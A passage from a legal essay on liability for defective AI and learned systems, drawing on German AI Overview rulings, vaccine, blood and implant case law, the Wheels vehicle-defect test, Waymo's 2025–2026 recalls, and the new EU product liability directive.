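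Google argued that informed users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), the court answered that a casual reader may take a self-contained statement at face value. The court added that the feature would lose much of its usefulness if people generally regarded the overviews as unreliable. This is a good reply to any company that advertises a system as a source of answers and then argues in its defence that users should not believe those answers.

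The unpredictability of the system's output also counted against Google. Google said that a machine-learning revision had removed the disputed text, but the court found that the algorithms could produce it again. By then, a search showed a new summary telling users not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company, so the system could evidently give a correct answer. DW quotes Google as stressing its investment in quality and pointing to the "vast majority" of overviews. A good average is no defence against a request for an order to stop particular false statements, which German law allows without proof of fault. A claim for damages would raise other issues.

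The ruling is preliminary, and MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reported in June that Google was contesting it. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) contrasts it with a Berlin court's decision four days later. The Berlin court declined to treat AI summaries as the search operator's own commercial statements, reasoning that users understand them as summaries of other websites. That case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, so the two rulings do not directly conflict.

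Another American case could involve the harm that was missing in *Walters*. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, says a Google summary falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued it. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, the company alleges that customers cancelled contracts as a result. A federal court sent the case back to a state court in January 2026, and 報新聞 had found no ruling on its merits by mid-November.

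### Vaccines and unavoidable risks

Courts heard the same defence decades earlier, in product liability cases over vaccines, blood and implants that injure a few of the people they are meant to help. Some courts have excused makers for failures they could not avoid. Others have treated unavoidability as irrelevant or have compared the product's failure rate with those of similar products.

The main American authority for excusing the maker is comment k to section 402A of the 1965 Restatement, the section that set out strict liability for defective products. It describes "unavoidably unsafe" products, which nobody can make safe for their intended use with existing knowledge. Its leading example is the rabies vaccine of the time, which often had serious side effects but which doctors were right to use because rabies was almost always fatal. Such a product is not defective if its benefits justify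 the risk and the maker prepares it properly and gives a proper warning.

Courts disagree about how far this principle extends. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), California's highest court applied it to prescription drugs in general, while many other states decide product by product whether the risk was unavoidable. A maker in those states needs evidence that no safer design would have provided the same benefit.

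Comment k also requires that a product be "properly prepared". In *Cunningham v. MacNeal Memorial Hospital* (1970), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a hospital could be strictly liable for blood infected with hepatitis, even if no test could have detected the virus. The court reasoned that comment k protects pure products with inherent dangers, and that infected blood is impure. Legislatures across the United States, evidently worried that strict liability would threaten the blood supply, responded with "blood shield" laws that generally exempt blood suppliers from it.

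### Infected blood and exploding bottles

An English court reached a similar result under European law. The European Community's 1985 product liability directive, which a new directive is replacing, calls a product defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect in all the circumstances. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), 114 people sued after transfusions infected them with hepatitis C. The earliest infections dated from 1988, before a screening test for the virus was available. Britain did not begin routine screening until September 1991.

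The blood authorities said that the public could expect only the precautions that were possible at the time. The judge, Burton, rejected this argument for roughly these reasons:

1. The directive was meant to spare injured people from having to prove fault.
2. To ask whether the producer could have avoided the infection would bring fault back in.
3. Avoidability is therefore not one of the circumstances that determine what people are entitled to expect.
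4. The public expected uninfected blood. Doctors knew that some bags carried hepatitis, but the public had not been told of that risk and had not accepted it.
5. An infected bag was therefore defective.

The directive also gave producers a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Burton held that this defence covers unknown risks, but not a known risk that nobody can detect in a particular bag. A company that says its failures are known and unavoidable therefore cannot use it, because it has admitted that the risk was known.

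Burton's reasoning is weakest at its third step. People may reasonably expect less of a product if nobody can make a safer one, and a court can take that into account without finding the producer careless. Two later English judges, Hickinbottom in *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016) and Andrews in *Gee v DePuy* (2018), accepted that avoidability can be relevant.

In German law, a maker's liability for an *Ausreißer*, or stray unit, depends on the type of claim. A stray unit is a single faulty item that leaves the factory even though the maker took every reasonable precaution. The maker is not liable for it under general negligence law, but is liable under the Product Liability Act, which implemented the 1985 directive. In 1995, the Federal Court of Justice applied the Act to a returnable mineral-water bottle that had exploded because of a fine crack. It held that consumers expect bottles without such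 cracks, even if the bottler has no technical means of finding them all. As in the blood case, the bottler could not rely on the defence for undiscoverable defects, because the danger of cracked bottles was well known.

### Pacemakers and hips

A pacemaker can belong to a suspect group without anyone knowing whether it is faulty. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the maker had found that a sealing component in some pacemakers could gradually degrade, which could drain the battery early and stop the device without warning. It advised doctors to consider replacing the affected models. Surgeons removed two patients' pacemakers, and nobody examined the devices before they were thrown away. The patients' health insurer sued for the cost of the operations.

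The EU's Court of Justice ruled that if pacemakers or implanted defibrillators in a group or production series have a potential defect, a court may classify every device in it as defective, without proof that a particular device had the fault. The judges stressed how much patients depend on these devices and referred to an "abnormal potential for damage". All pacemakers can fail, so the defect lay in the abnormal risk. The insurer could also recover the cost of replacement surgery if it was needed to remove that risk. In a related case about some implanted defibrillators, the national court still had to decide whether switching off a faulty magnetic switch would have been enough.

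Artificial hips raise the problem of comparison more directly, because all of them wear and many eventually need replacing. In *Gee v DePuy*, 312 people sued over a hip joint with metal surfaces. As the joint wore, it released metal particles that could damage the surrounding tissue. Mrs Justice Andrews ruled that this tendency was not a defect in itself, since people could not expect an artificial hip never to fail. The claimants had to show that, when the joint came onto the market, its risk of early failure was abnormally high by the standards of comparable hips. The main evidence was the revision rate, the share of implants that surgeons have to replace within a given period, such as ten years.

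The claimants did not prove a large enough difference, and DePuy won. Revision rates can be misleading because they depend partly on surgeons' decisions. Once surgeons worry about metal hips, they may replace one sooner than they would a plastic-lined hip with similar symptoms. A higher rate can then reflect greater caution as well as a worse implant.

The UK Supreme Court considered another metal hip in *Hastings v Finsbury* (2022). Hastings received the implant in 2009 and had it replaced in 2012. Both sides accepted that the release of metal particles did not in itself make the hip defective, and that the court should ask whether it was less safe than existing hips of other types. Hastings pointed to doctors' concerns about metal hips, the product's withdrawal from the market and official safety notices. The court held that this evidence could not prove a defect, because fuller statistical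 analysis had undermined the figures for revision surgery behind the notices. A warning or recall is a reason to investigate a product's failure rate, but the rate still has to be measured.

### The missed tumour under each rule

The table shows how the rules apply to two tumours that the skin-cancer classifier missed. Nobody could have recognised the first from its photograph. The second was a pale melanoma that a retrained model would have caught.

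| Rule | Unrecognisable tumour | Pale melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidability excuses the maker (comment k) | Probably no defect, if the warnings were adequate and the benefits justify the risk | The excuse fails if the maker could reasonably have retrained the model before the sale |
| Unavoidability is irrelevant (*A v National Blood Authority*) | Defect, if the court treats a wrong diagnosis like an infected bag of blood | The same result |
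| Comparison decides (*Gee* and *Hastings*) | No defect if the system's miss rate is normal for comparable products | Defect if the system misses abnormally many such tumours |

Comment k would protect the maker only from errors it could not have avoided. In the earlier breakdown of a 6% error rate, those made up only 2 percentage points, and better inputs could have reduced even these. The comparison with the rabies vaccine is also strained, because someone bitten by a rabid dog had no other treatment, while most patients with a suspicious mole can see a dermatologist. The defence is stronger when the tool is used in a rural clinic whose patients would otherwise get no examination.

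How the blood case applies to a diagnostic classifier depends on what the court regards as the product. If the product is the classifier, every copy is the same and none corresponds to the infected bag. If each diagnosis is a separate product, every miss is a defect, including those that the best possible predictor would make. The first view fits better when a clinic buys software, although a patient who pays for a single diagnosis may see it differently. Under German law, the maker of a device that differs from the others, such as one with a damaged chip, might escape liability for negligence but not under the Product Liability Act.

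The maker could also rely on Burton's fourth step and argue that patients had accepted the risk because it published the system's accuracy. But in the example used to compare alternative designs, a patient who reads "94% accurate" has not accepted a one-in-five chance that a melanoma will be missed. For the disclosure to count, the maker would at least have to publish the miss rate, preferably by type of tumour.

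Comparison seems the fairest of the three rules for a learned system, because it neither excuses every known error nor treats every error as a defect. But it needs good data. Suppose a rival system misses only 5 of 50 melanomas. Two equally good systems, each tested on a different 50 patients with melanoma, would differ by at least that much about one time in five. A reliable comparison needs about 200 melanomas per system, according to the sample-size formula used earlier.

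What the classifier is compared with can also decide the case. It may miss more cancers than a specialist but fewer than a family doctor, and a poor classifier will look normal if every product on the market is poor. If a comparison limited to pale melanomas showed that the classifier was abnormally weak at detecting them, the reasoning in *Boston Scientific* could make every copy of that version defective, and patients the classifier had cleared might recover the cost of a new examination.

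## How many failures make a safety defect

Failure rates also matter in US vehicle safety law, which aims to prevent injuries rather than compensate for them. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, a manufacturer that discovers a safety defect must notify owners. Amendments in 1974 generally require it to repair the defect for free too. If the manufacturer refuses, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order such a recall. The Act does not specify how many failures amount to a defect, so courts have had to decide.

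### The Wheels case

The leading decision is *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), known as "Wheels", from the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. General Motors (GM) fitted about 200,000 pickup trucks from model years 1960 to 1965 with a three-piece wheel that sometimes broke. The government collected sworn statements from 160 owners, who reported 436 broken wheels. Its statistician estimated that contacting every owner known to have reported a failure would have raised the total to 1,503. GM had installed 810,000 of these wheels, so the two totals correspond to failure rates of about 0.05% and 0.19%.

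The trial judge ruled that a large number of failures proved a defect, whatever their cause. GM wanted to count only the wheels that broke on trucks loaded within its limits, and it blamed owners who had overloaded their trucks with heavy campers. The appeals court rejected both positions. It ruled that a component has a defect if it suffers "a significant number of failures" in normal use, and explained the test roughly as follows:

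- "Significant" means more than a trivial number. It need not be a large share of the components sold. Courts should consider the failure rate, the rates of comparable components and how important the component is to safe driving.
- Failures from age and wear do not count, because nobody can make tyres that never wear out. A wheel, however, should last as long as the truck.
- Failures from foreseeable misuse do count. GM's own lawyer had said that "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion".
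- The manufacturer can defend itself by proving that the failures came from abuse it could not have foreseen, such as loading a wheel with four times its specified weight.

The government does not have to explain why the component failed, but it must show that the failures create an unreasonable risk. The court sent the case back for trial because some owners had described very heavy loads. One truck weighed 9,700 pounds, although the limit for trucks with these wheels was at most 6,700. But GM had put a plate on every truck listing a maximum of 7,500 pounds, and more than 40 owners had believed it.

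### A defect without any failures

NHTSA (2016) explained how it would apply the Act to automated driving. It regards software, including later updates, as vehicle equipment. The agency needs a record of failures, as in Wheels, only when nobody knows why a component fails. When the cause of a software problem is known, NHTSA considers that a defect exists "regardless of whether there have been any actual performance failures".

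The guidance is not binding, so a court could disagree. It makes sense for ordinary code, because a coding mistake is a systematic fault, present in every copy, and waiting for failures would only allow people to be injured.

A recall still requires an unreasonable risk, which NHTSA judges by how often the hazard is likely to occur in future and how serious it would be. The agency cites a 1977 ruling about carburettors that could cause engine fires, in which the court considered even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries unreasonable.

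The table applies the two tests to invented problems with a learned driver, a driving system that gets much of its behaviour from training. Each risk is assumed to be serious enough for a recall.

| | No failures on the road | Twenty failures on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Cause known | In simulation, the car misreads half-folded stop arms because its training data contained none. Defect under the guidance only | The same problem has led to 20 violations. Defect under both tests |
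| Cause unknown | Engineers suspect a weakness but have not found one. No defect under either test | The car has passed 20 stopped buses for reasons nobody can explain. Defect under Wheels only |

Both tests become harder to apply to such a system. The number of failures depends on the size of the fleet as well as the quality of the driving. If 3,000 robotaxis each meet two stopped school buses on each of 180 school days, they will have about 1.08 million encounters a year. At an error rate of one in 100,000, they will commit about 11 violations a year, while a fleet of 300 with the same software will commit about one. A court that considered only the number of failures would penalise the larger company for its size. The exclusions in Wheels would not help that company much, since software does not wear out and a robotaxi has no private owner to overload it.

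The guidance depends on what counts as a known cause. Developers of a machine-learned driving system always know of some situations that it handles badly because of gaps in its training data. If every such limitation were a defect, the system would always be defective, so the requirement of unreasonable risk has to exclude the minor ones. Under the guidance, a company that investigates its failures thoroughly may also have to recall its cars earlier than one that doesn't investigate, because it will find causes.

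### From one bus in Atlanta to a recall

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, went through both kinds of inquiry. On September 22, 2025, one of its cars came out of a side street in Atlanta beside a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued down the other side of the bus.

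NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Waymo's cars on October 17, based on one media report. The cars had driven 100 million miles by July and were adding about two million a week. The agency inferred from this mileage and its discussions with the company that "the likelihood of other prior similar incidents is high".

The agency was right to suspect that the incident was not isolated, but the mileage was weak evidence of earlier incidents. Waymo later traced the behaviour to software that reached most of its cars in mid-September. If that is correct, nearly all of the 100 million miles came from earlier versions. Miles are also the wrong unit, because a car can only fail in this way when it meets a stopped bus. In December, NHTSA asked Waymo how often each car had met one (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025).

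The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations since the start of the school year. In one, a car passed a school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road (district letter, quoted in Michigan Public, 2025). The district asked Waymo to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off times. On November 24, NHTSA asked the company whether it would comply, whether it had a software fix and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

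By then, Waymo had already installed a fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of the cause. The software had long included a feature to stop the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. As a result, it could classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way and needing to move. The feature had not caused this problem before.

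Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such incidents. On October 30, a safety committee decided on an urgent update, which reached all affected cars between November 5 and 17. On December 2, the company's Safety Board reviewed the problem, including how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decided to recall the cars. Waymo filed the report on December 10. In it, the company linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all from between September 25 and November 14, and reported no collisions.

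The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. In Wheels, the government could identify fewer than one broken wheel in 500. Most of Waymo's cars may never have passed a stopped bus, but they all had the same software and could have done so in the same situation. Waymo owned all the cars and had already updated them, so none had to go to a garage.

Under the 2016 guidance, finding the cause in October was enough to establish a defect if the risk was unreasonable. Waymo decided on a recall at least a month later. Under *Wheels*, the case depended on the number of violations. Twelve citations in seven weeks, for a manoeuvre that can kill a child, would probably have been significant enough to establish a defect too.

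### The incidents after the fix

The Robot Report says that five of Austin's 19 incidents occurred after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* dates those five to November, when Waymo was still installing the update, so they are weak evidence that it failed. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* mentions a further incident on December 1, which is better evidence because every affected car had the update by then.

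The best-documented case came on January 12, 2026. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students in Austin. The car sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", although the bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles, none of them Waymo's, also passed it.

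The car had stopped correctly, so this failure differs from the one Waymo described in its recall. The remote worker made the mistake, but the system let one wrong answer override what the car could detect. In its 2016 guidance, NHTSA warned that a design may be unreasonably risky if it does not guard against foreseeable errors by a driver. The same reasoning should apply to a person who answers questions for the car from another state. In its information request, NHTSA had defined Waymo's driving system to include related systems "on or off the vehicle" and had asked specifically about remote assistance.

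On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation and opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports NHTSA's statement that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had completed the fix, and mentions six violations that Atlanta public schools recorded. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

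Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. The company also promised to answer NHTSA's questions and welcomed further discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

### A failed repair or another cause

The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though NHTSA says most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while the period after the fix may include about nine months of school. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the two months before the fix was complete and 30 in the nine months after it. Then 60% of the incidents came after the fix, even though the monthly rate fell by two thirds. If Waymo's fleet also grew, the rate per car would have fallen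 further.

Better reporting could also have raised the later count. By December 2025, the school district, journalists and NHTSA were watching for violations, and NHTSA had asked Waymo to disclose every case of a car passing a bus with its stop arm extended. But the request also covered the previous three years, and more complete records cannot explain why a car passed a bus.

To show that the repair itself failed, investigators would need logs in which an updated car again decided that it was blocking the bus. They could also replay recorded encounters on the software from before and after the fix. The January 12 incident proves that there was at least one other cause. If the remaining incidents have many unrelated causes and are rare among all encounters with stopped buses, they would look more like residual errors. NHTSA asked for the number of encounters, but outsiders cannot calculate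 the error rate without a published figure.

Waymo's reply is better evidence of a later improvement than of a successful repair in November. The 12 citations linked to the fault came in about seven weeks, or 1.7 a week. At that rate, several months without a citation would be practically impossible, even allowing for the summer holidays. The claim therefore suggests a real drop in violations, provided that schools and police kept issuing citations as before. But it covers only the period since March, which suggests that citations continued for up to four months after the update. A citation also requires someone to record the violation and decide to issue a ticket, so a lack of citations does not prove a lack of violations.

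Whether the recall worked also depends on how the defect is described. In Waymo's report, the defect is that a stopped car may set off again too early because its software calculates that it is in the way. The November update may have fixed that completely. But if the defect is that Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses, it also includes a remote worker's mistake, and the remedy was incomplete. Wheels supports the broader description, because the government can prove a defect from performance failures without showing that they share a cause. A narrow description helps engineers, who need something specific to repair, but if manufacturers could always use narrow descriptions, they might declare each defect fixed while the same dangerous behaviour continued.

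### Better than a human driver

Waymo's comparison with human drivers suggests a broader defence. Axios reports the company's belief that the November update made its cars better than humans at stopping for school buses, and its statement that they have "12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians". As an argument against a finding of defect, it would run like this:

1. A safety defect requires an unreasonable risk.
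2. Human drivers often pass stopped school buses illegally.
3. The robotaxi does so less often, so replacing human drivers with robotaxis reduces the risk.
4. A product that reduces the risk does not create an unreasonable one, and therefore has no safety defect.

The second step is plausible. On January 12, five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them while the Waymo car was waiting. The third step needs evidence, but Waymo's recall report mentions human violation rates without giving figures for them or for Waymo's own rate.

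Even if the first three steps are true, the conclusion does not follow. Suppose human drivers illegally pass one stopped bus in 100, a robotaxi with a software fault passes one in 500, and the repaired robotaxi passes one in 2,000. Over 100,000 encounters, humans would commit 1,000 violations, the faulty robotaxi 200 and the repaired one 50. The faulty robotaxi is much safer than a human driver, but a software update would prevent 150 of its 200 violations. Failing to make the update is unreasonable if it is cheap and creates no new danger.

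The law also compares vehicles and their parts with similar products rather than with human drivers. Wheels refers to comparable components, and NHTSA's guidance, citing a later case about GM's "X-Cars", refers to peer vehicles. The natural comparison for a robotaxi would be another company's robotaxi, or the same car running an earlier version of its software. The August release was worse than the earlier software, however well the cars performed compared with humans.

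A robotaxi fleet can also have a low overall crash rate and still be dangerous in one type of situation, just as a skin-cancer classifier that is accurate overall can miss most pale melanomas. When one human driver misreads a sign, the next may read it correctly, but thousands of robotaxis can share the same weakness. On May 18, 2026, seven Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area.

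An average also can't show whether a car drove carefully enough on a particular occasion. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported minor injuries. NHTSA opened a separate investigation into whether the car had driven with appropriate caution, given that children were arriving at school.

Human performance is more relevant to deciding whether to keep the cars on the road during a repair. In the example above, taking the faulty robotaxis out of service would increase violations if all their passengers switched to human drivers. Waymo could have made that argument against Austin's request, but it would have needed to publish the rates. The argument would not have shown that there was nothing to repair. Waymo's Safety Board looked at human violation rates and still chose a recall.

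### Restricting where the cars drive

Waymo responded to other problems in 2026 by keeping its cars away from the situations they handled badly. The table compares the school-bus recall with three later ones.

| Recall | Vehicles | Events described | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 citations and an earlier event without one | Urgent software update, with no pause in service |
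| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | 1 | Limits on where and in what weather the cars drive |
| Construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | 13 | Limits on freeway driving |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 | Withdrawal from freeways |

The flood recall followed a single event. On April 20, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep and slowed down, but still drove into it. Waymo restricted its service the same day and decided on a recall four days later. One failure would hardly be a "significant number" under Wheels, but it showed how the software could respond to floods on faster roads, so the recall fits the 2016 guidance better than it fits Wheels. Nothing had broken, so the problem was a performance limitation, but Waymo still reported it as a defect. When NHTSA acknowledged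 the recall, Waymo had not supplied a final remedy, and the agency required an amended report.

Waymo took longer to deal with construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past signs closing freeway ramps. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes, then imposed restrictions again after the seven cars entered closed lanes in May. It said the software may have given too much weight to avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone. Waymo began installing new software on June 16 and resumed freeway driving on June 25.

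*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the problem then returned, with eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. None caused a collision or injury. California's motor vehicle department called Waymo's driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard" and banned it, and Waymo soon stopped freeway trips nationwide. The other recall that day concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled them to. As with the school buses, new incidents after a software update could mean that the repair had failed or that they had another cause.

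In Pai's formula for the probability of failure, a software repair changes w(x), which records whether the system gets input x wrong. A restriction reduces Pr(x), how often the system meets that input. The company can therefore impose one before it understands the cause, and a properly enforced restriction will work even if there are several causes. But passengers lose part of the service, and the underlying weakness remains. A restriction also has to cover the right situations. Waymo can avoid freeways completely, but a flood may appear on a road that its weather rules treat as safe.

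School buses are harder to avoid than freeways, because they stop on ordinary streets, but they run at predictable times. In November 2025, Austin's school district asked Waymo not to operate at those times, and Waymo refused because it believed its update was sufficient. The car that passed a bus at about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, while students were boarding, would not have been in service if Waymo had agreed.

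## Proving a defect when the cause is unknown

Waymo owned its cars and their software, so its engineers could trace the school-bus violations to a particular release. Someone injured by an AI system may have only a screenshot. The log may be missing, the company may have retired the model, or nobody may have described this kind of failure before. Courts then have to decide whether the injured person can win without identifying what caused the failure.

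### What incident records leave out

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, tried to classify AI failures from public records. They started from a list of more than 800 cases, crowdsourced from journalism professionals. They kept 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which the reported harm came from a failure of the technology, and sorted them into four groups:

- impossible tasks, such as inferring criminality from a face
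- engineering failures, such as a missing safety feature
- failures after release, such as unexpected interactions
- false or exaggerated claims about what a product can do

One of their examples is Michigan's MIDAS system, which falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment-benefit fraud. One of those people, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

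The groups are useful as a checklist of possible causes, but the cases can't show how common each cause is. The list contains only failures that somebody noticed and reported, and it has no count of correct outputs. A missed tumour might never appear on it, because one wrong diagnosis rarely makes the news and the patient may not know that software analysed the photograph.

The AI Incident Database has a similar weakness. Its *Donna Fernihough* page lists two reports about a patient who had a stroke on the day of her sinus surgery, and describes AI's role only as alleged. According to Sidhu and colleagues, one classification scheme that the database hosts marks each technical cause as "known" or "potential". Nobody has applied any of the database's schemes to every incident.

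Companies' own monitoring has gaps too. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They add that AI agents' memory systems may not preserve enough information for an investigation.

Since 2022, lawmakers have begun requiring incident reports. The EU AI Act requires them, and California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York has adopted the same definition. The definition covers events such as losing control of a model that then kills or injures someone, so a missed tumour would not qualify. A report to an authority also doesn't give an injured person the underlying records.

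Even complete records may not reveal a cause. In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022), researchers mostly from the European Commission worked through cases involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in schools. They assumed that the company would hand over its documentation, training data and logs, but concluded that experts would still struggle to prove a defect, partly because learned models rely on statistical associations that are hard to interpret. They recommended easing the burden of proof. Their argument is strongest when a claimant has to explain how the model reached its output, and weaker when an expert can rerun the input on a repaired model.

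### Inferring a defect from a malfunction

In 1863, an English court let a jury infer negligence after a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by. The malfunction doctrine applies similar reasoning to products. According to *Restatement Third, Torts*, an article on the 1998 Restatement, every US jurisdiction lets a plaintiff prove a defect without identifying its type. Section 3 of the Restatement allows a court to infer that a defect present at the time of sale caused the harm, if two conditions hold:

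1. The incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect.
2. In this case, it did not result solely from other causes.

Judge Porter (2026), in *Millentine Coates v. Ford Motor Company*, lists the evidence that can support the inference. It includes the malfunction itself, expert testimony about possible causes, the product's age, similar accidents, the elimination of other causes, and proof that such accidents don't happen without a manufacturing defect.

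Coates said that the airbags in her 14-year-old Ford went off without a collision, and that she then lost control and hit a hillside. The car's control module should have recorded the deployment but recorded nothing, and neither side could explain why. The appeals court still ruled for Ford. It held that the doctrine did not apply when the module was available and nobody had taken it apart, even though Coates's own expert had proposed doing so. Other courts have allowed the doctrine when the product still exists. The appeals court also found the evidence too speculative. The car had been in earlier accidents, and mechanics had replaced its engine and repaired its wiring.

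The unexplained gap in the record therefore did not help Coates. If courts apply the same rule to software, only a company that has kept its retired model can insist that the plaintiff examine it, which gives companies some reason to keep old versions.

Whether a wrong output meets the first condition depends on how often sound products do the same thing. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a product has a fault, given the event, is

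P(fault | event) = P(event | fault) · P(fault) / P(event)

The table applies the formula to invented figures. In the melanoma columns, the fault affects only some clinics' copies of the classifier, and a copy without the fault misses one melanoma in five, as in the earlier example.

| | Airbag goes off without a collision | One missed melanoma | Five missed melanomas in a row at one clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
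| Share of products with the fault | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance of the event with the fault | 10% | 60% | 7.8% |
| Chance of the event without it | 1 in 10 million | 20% | 0.03% |
| Chance that this product has the fault | 99% | 3% | 71% |

One missed melanoma is very weak evidence of a malfunction, because a classifier that works as released misses melanomas regularly. Five misses in a row are much stronger evidence if they are independent. Some single outputs are also strong evidence. For example, if a deterministic classifier that nobody has updated gives a different answer for the same file, something has almost certainly gone wrong.

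The doctrine helps less when every copy has the same weakness, such as a poor detection rate for pale melanomas. The patient then has to show that this weakness makes the design defective, and a single miss is weak evidence of that.

To meet the second condition, the patient has to rule out other explanations, such as a badly blurred photograph or a clinic that used the software wrongly. That is nearly impossible if nobody saved the photograph. The word "solely" helps the patient a little, because a slightly blurred photograph would not defeat the claim if a defect also contributed to the miss.

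Even a visible malfunction may not be enough to win a case. *A Broken Theory* (Beglinger, 2019), which argues that surgical robots need a new doctrine, begins with the case of Roland Mracek, a prostate cancer patient whose surgical robot displayed error messages during his operation. He lost because he had no expert evidence that the malfunction had caused his injuries, which included erectile dysfunction, a common complication of prostate surgery.

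### Software faults in a Toyota

*Bookout v. Toyota* shows how a plaintiff can succeed when nobody can reproduce the failure. In 2007, a 2005 Toyota Camry sped out of control in Oklahoma. The crash injured the driver, Jean Bookout, and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Toyota blamed driver error.

Michael Barr, a software expert who had examined Toyota's source code, told the jury that corrupted memory could stop a program that helped control the throttle, and that the car's safety checks might not catch it. Nobody could prove this had happened in Bookout's car, since such a failure might leave no trace. But long skid marks suggested she had tried to stop. In October 2013, the jury awarded $3 million in compensation, and the parties settled before the jury decided on punitive damages.

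Beyond the unexplained accident itself, the plaintiffs identified faults that could have caused it and had physical evidence against Toyota's explanation. The verdict set no precedent, and it does not prove that software caused the crash.

An expert can't read a neural network as Barr read Toyota's code, but testing could provide similar evidence. If tests showed that the skin-cancer classifier missed 40% of pale melanomas and the patient's tumour was pale, the patient would have evidence of a weakness in the classifier that matched the injury. The patient would still need evidence against other explanations, such as a blurred photograph.

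### The new European rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) deals with missing evidence more directly. It replaces the 1985 product liability directive and covers products that companies put on the market or into service after December 8, 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on December 9 under neither directive, because the old one covers only products launched before that day. The EU corrected the date in May 2026, but the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* still gives the original date.

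Member states have until December 9, 2026, to put the directive into national law. If a state misses this deadline, injured people generally can't rely on the directive against a private company, though national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. States may not adopt stricter or weaker rules except where the directive allows it.

A classifier sold in 2025 will stay under the old rules unless its maker substantially modifies it. A major software update or an AI system's continued learning can count as a substantial modification.

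The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and AI developers as manufacturers. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product can be liable for it. The European Union states in the directive's explanatory recitals that information is not a product, so courts may still have to decide whether a chatbot's dangerous advice is a software failure or merely information.

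The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Only individuals can claim compensation. Purely financial losses, privacy violations and discrimination do not qualify on their own. A person falsely accused by a chatbot would normally need another legal basis for a claim.

**Defectiveness.** The directive keeps the 1985 test, the safety that people are entitled to expect, and adds the safety that the law requires. Several of the circumstances that courts must consider matter for learned systems:

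- the product's ability to keep learning after release
- its foreseeable use, including some misuse
- safety requirements and recalls, although a recall does not create a presumption of a defect
- the time when it left the maker's control, which may be long after the sale if the maker can still update it
- for a product meant to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, its failure to do so

The last item could help the patient, because the purpose of a skin-cancer classifier is arguably to prevent the harm an undetected tumour causes. But courts only have to take a failure to prevent that harm into account, so not every miss would be a defect. Under the recitals, a maker can't make a defective product safe by listing its side effects, and one who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes. Both points weaken the defence that everyone knows AI makes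 mistakes. However, the existence of a better product is not enough to prove a defect, so the patient can't win merely by pointing to a newer model.

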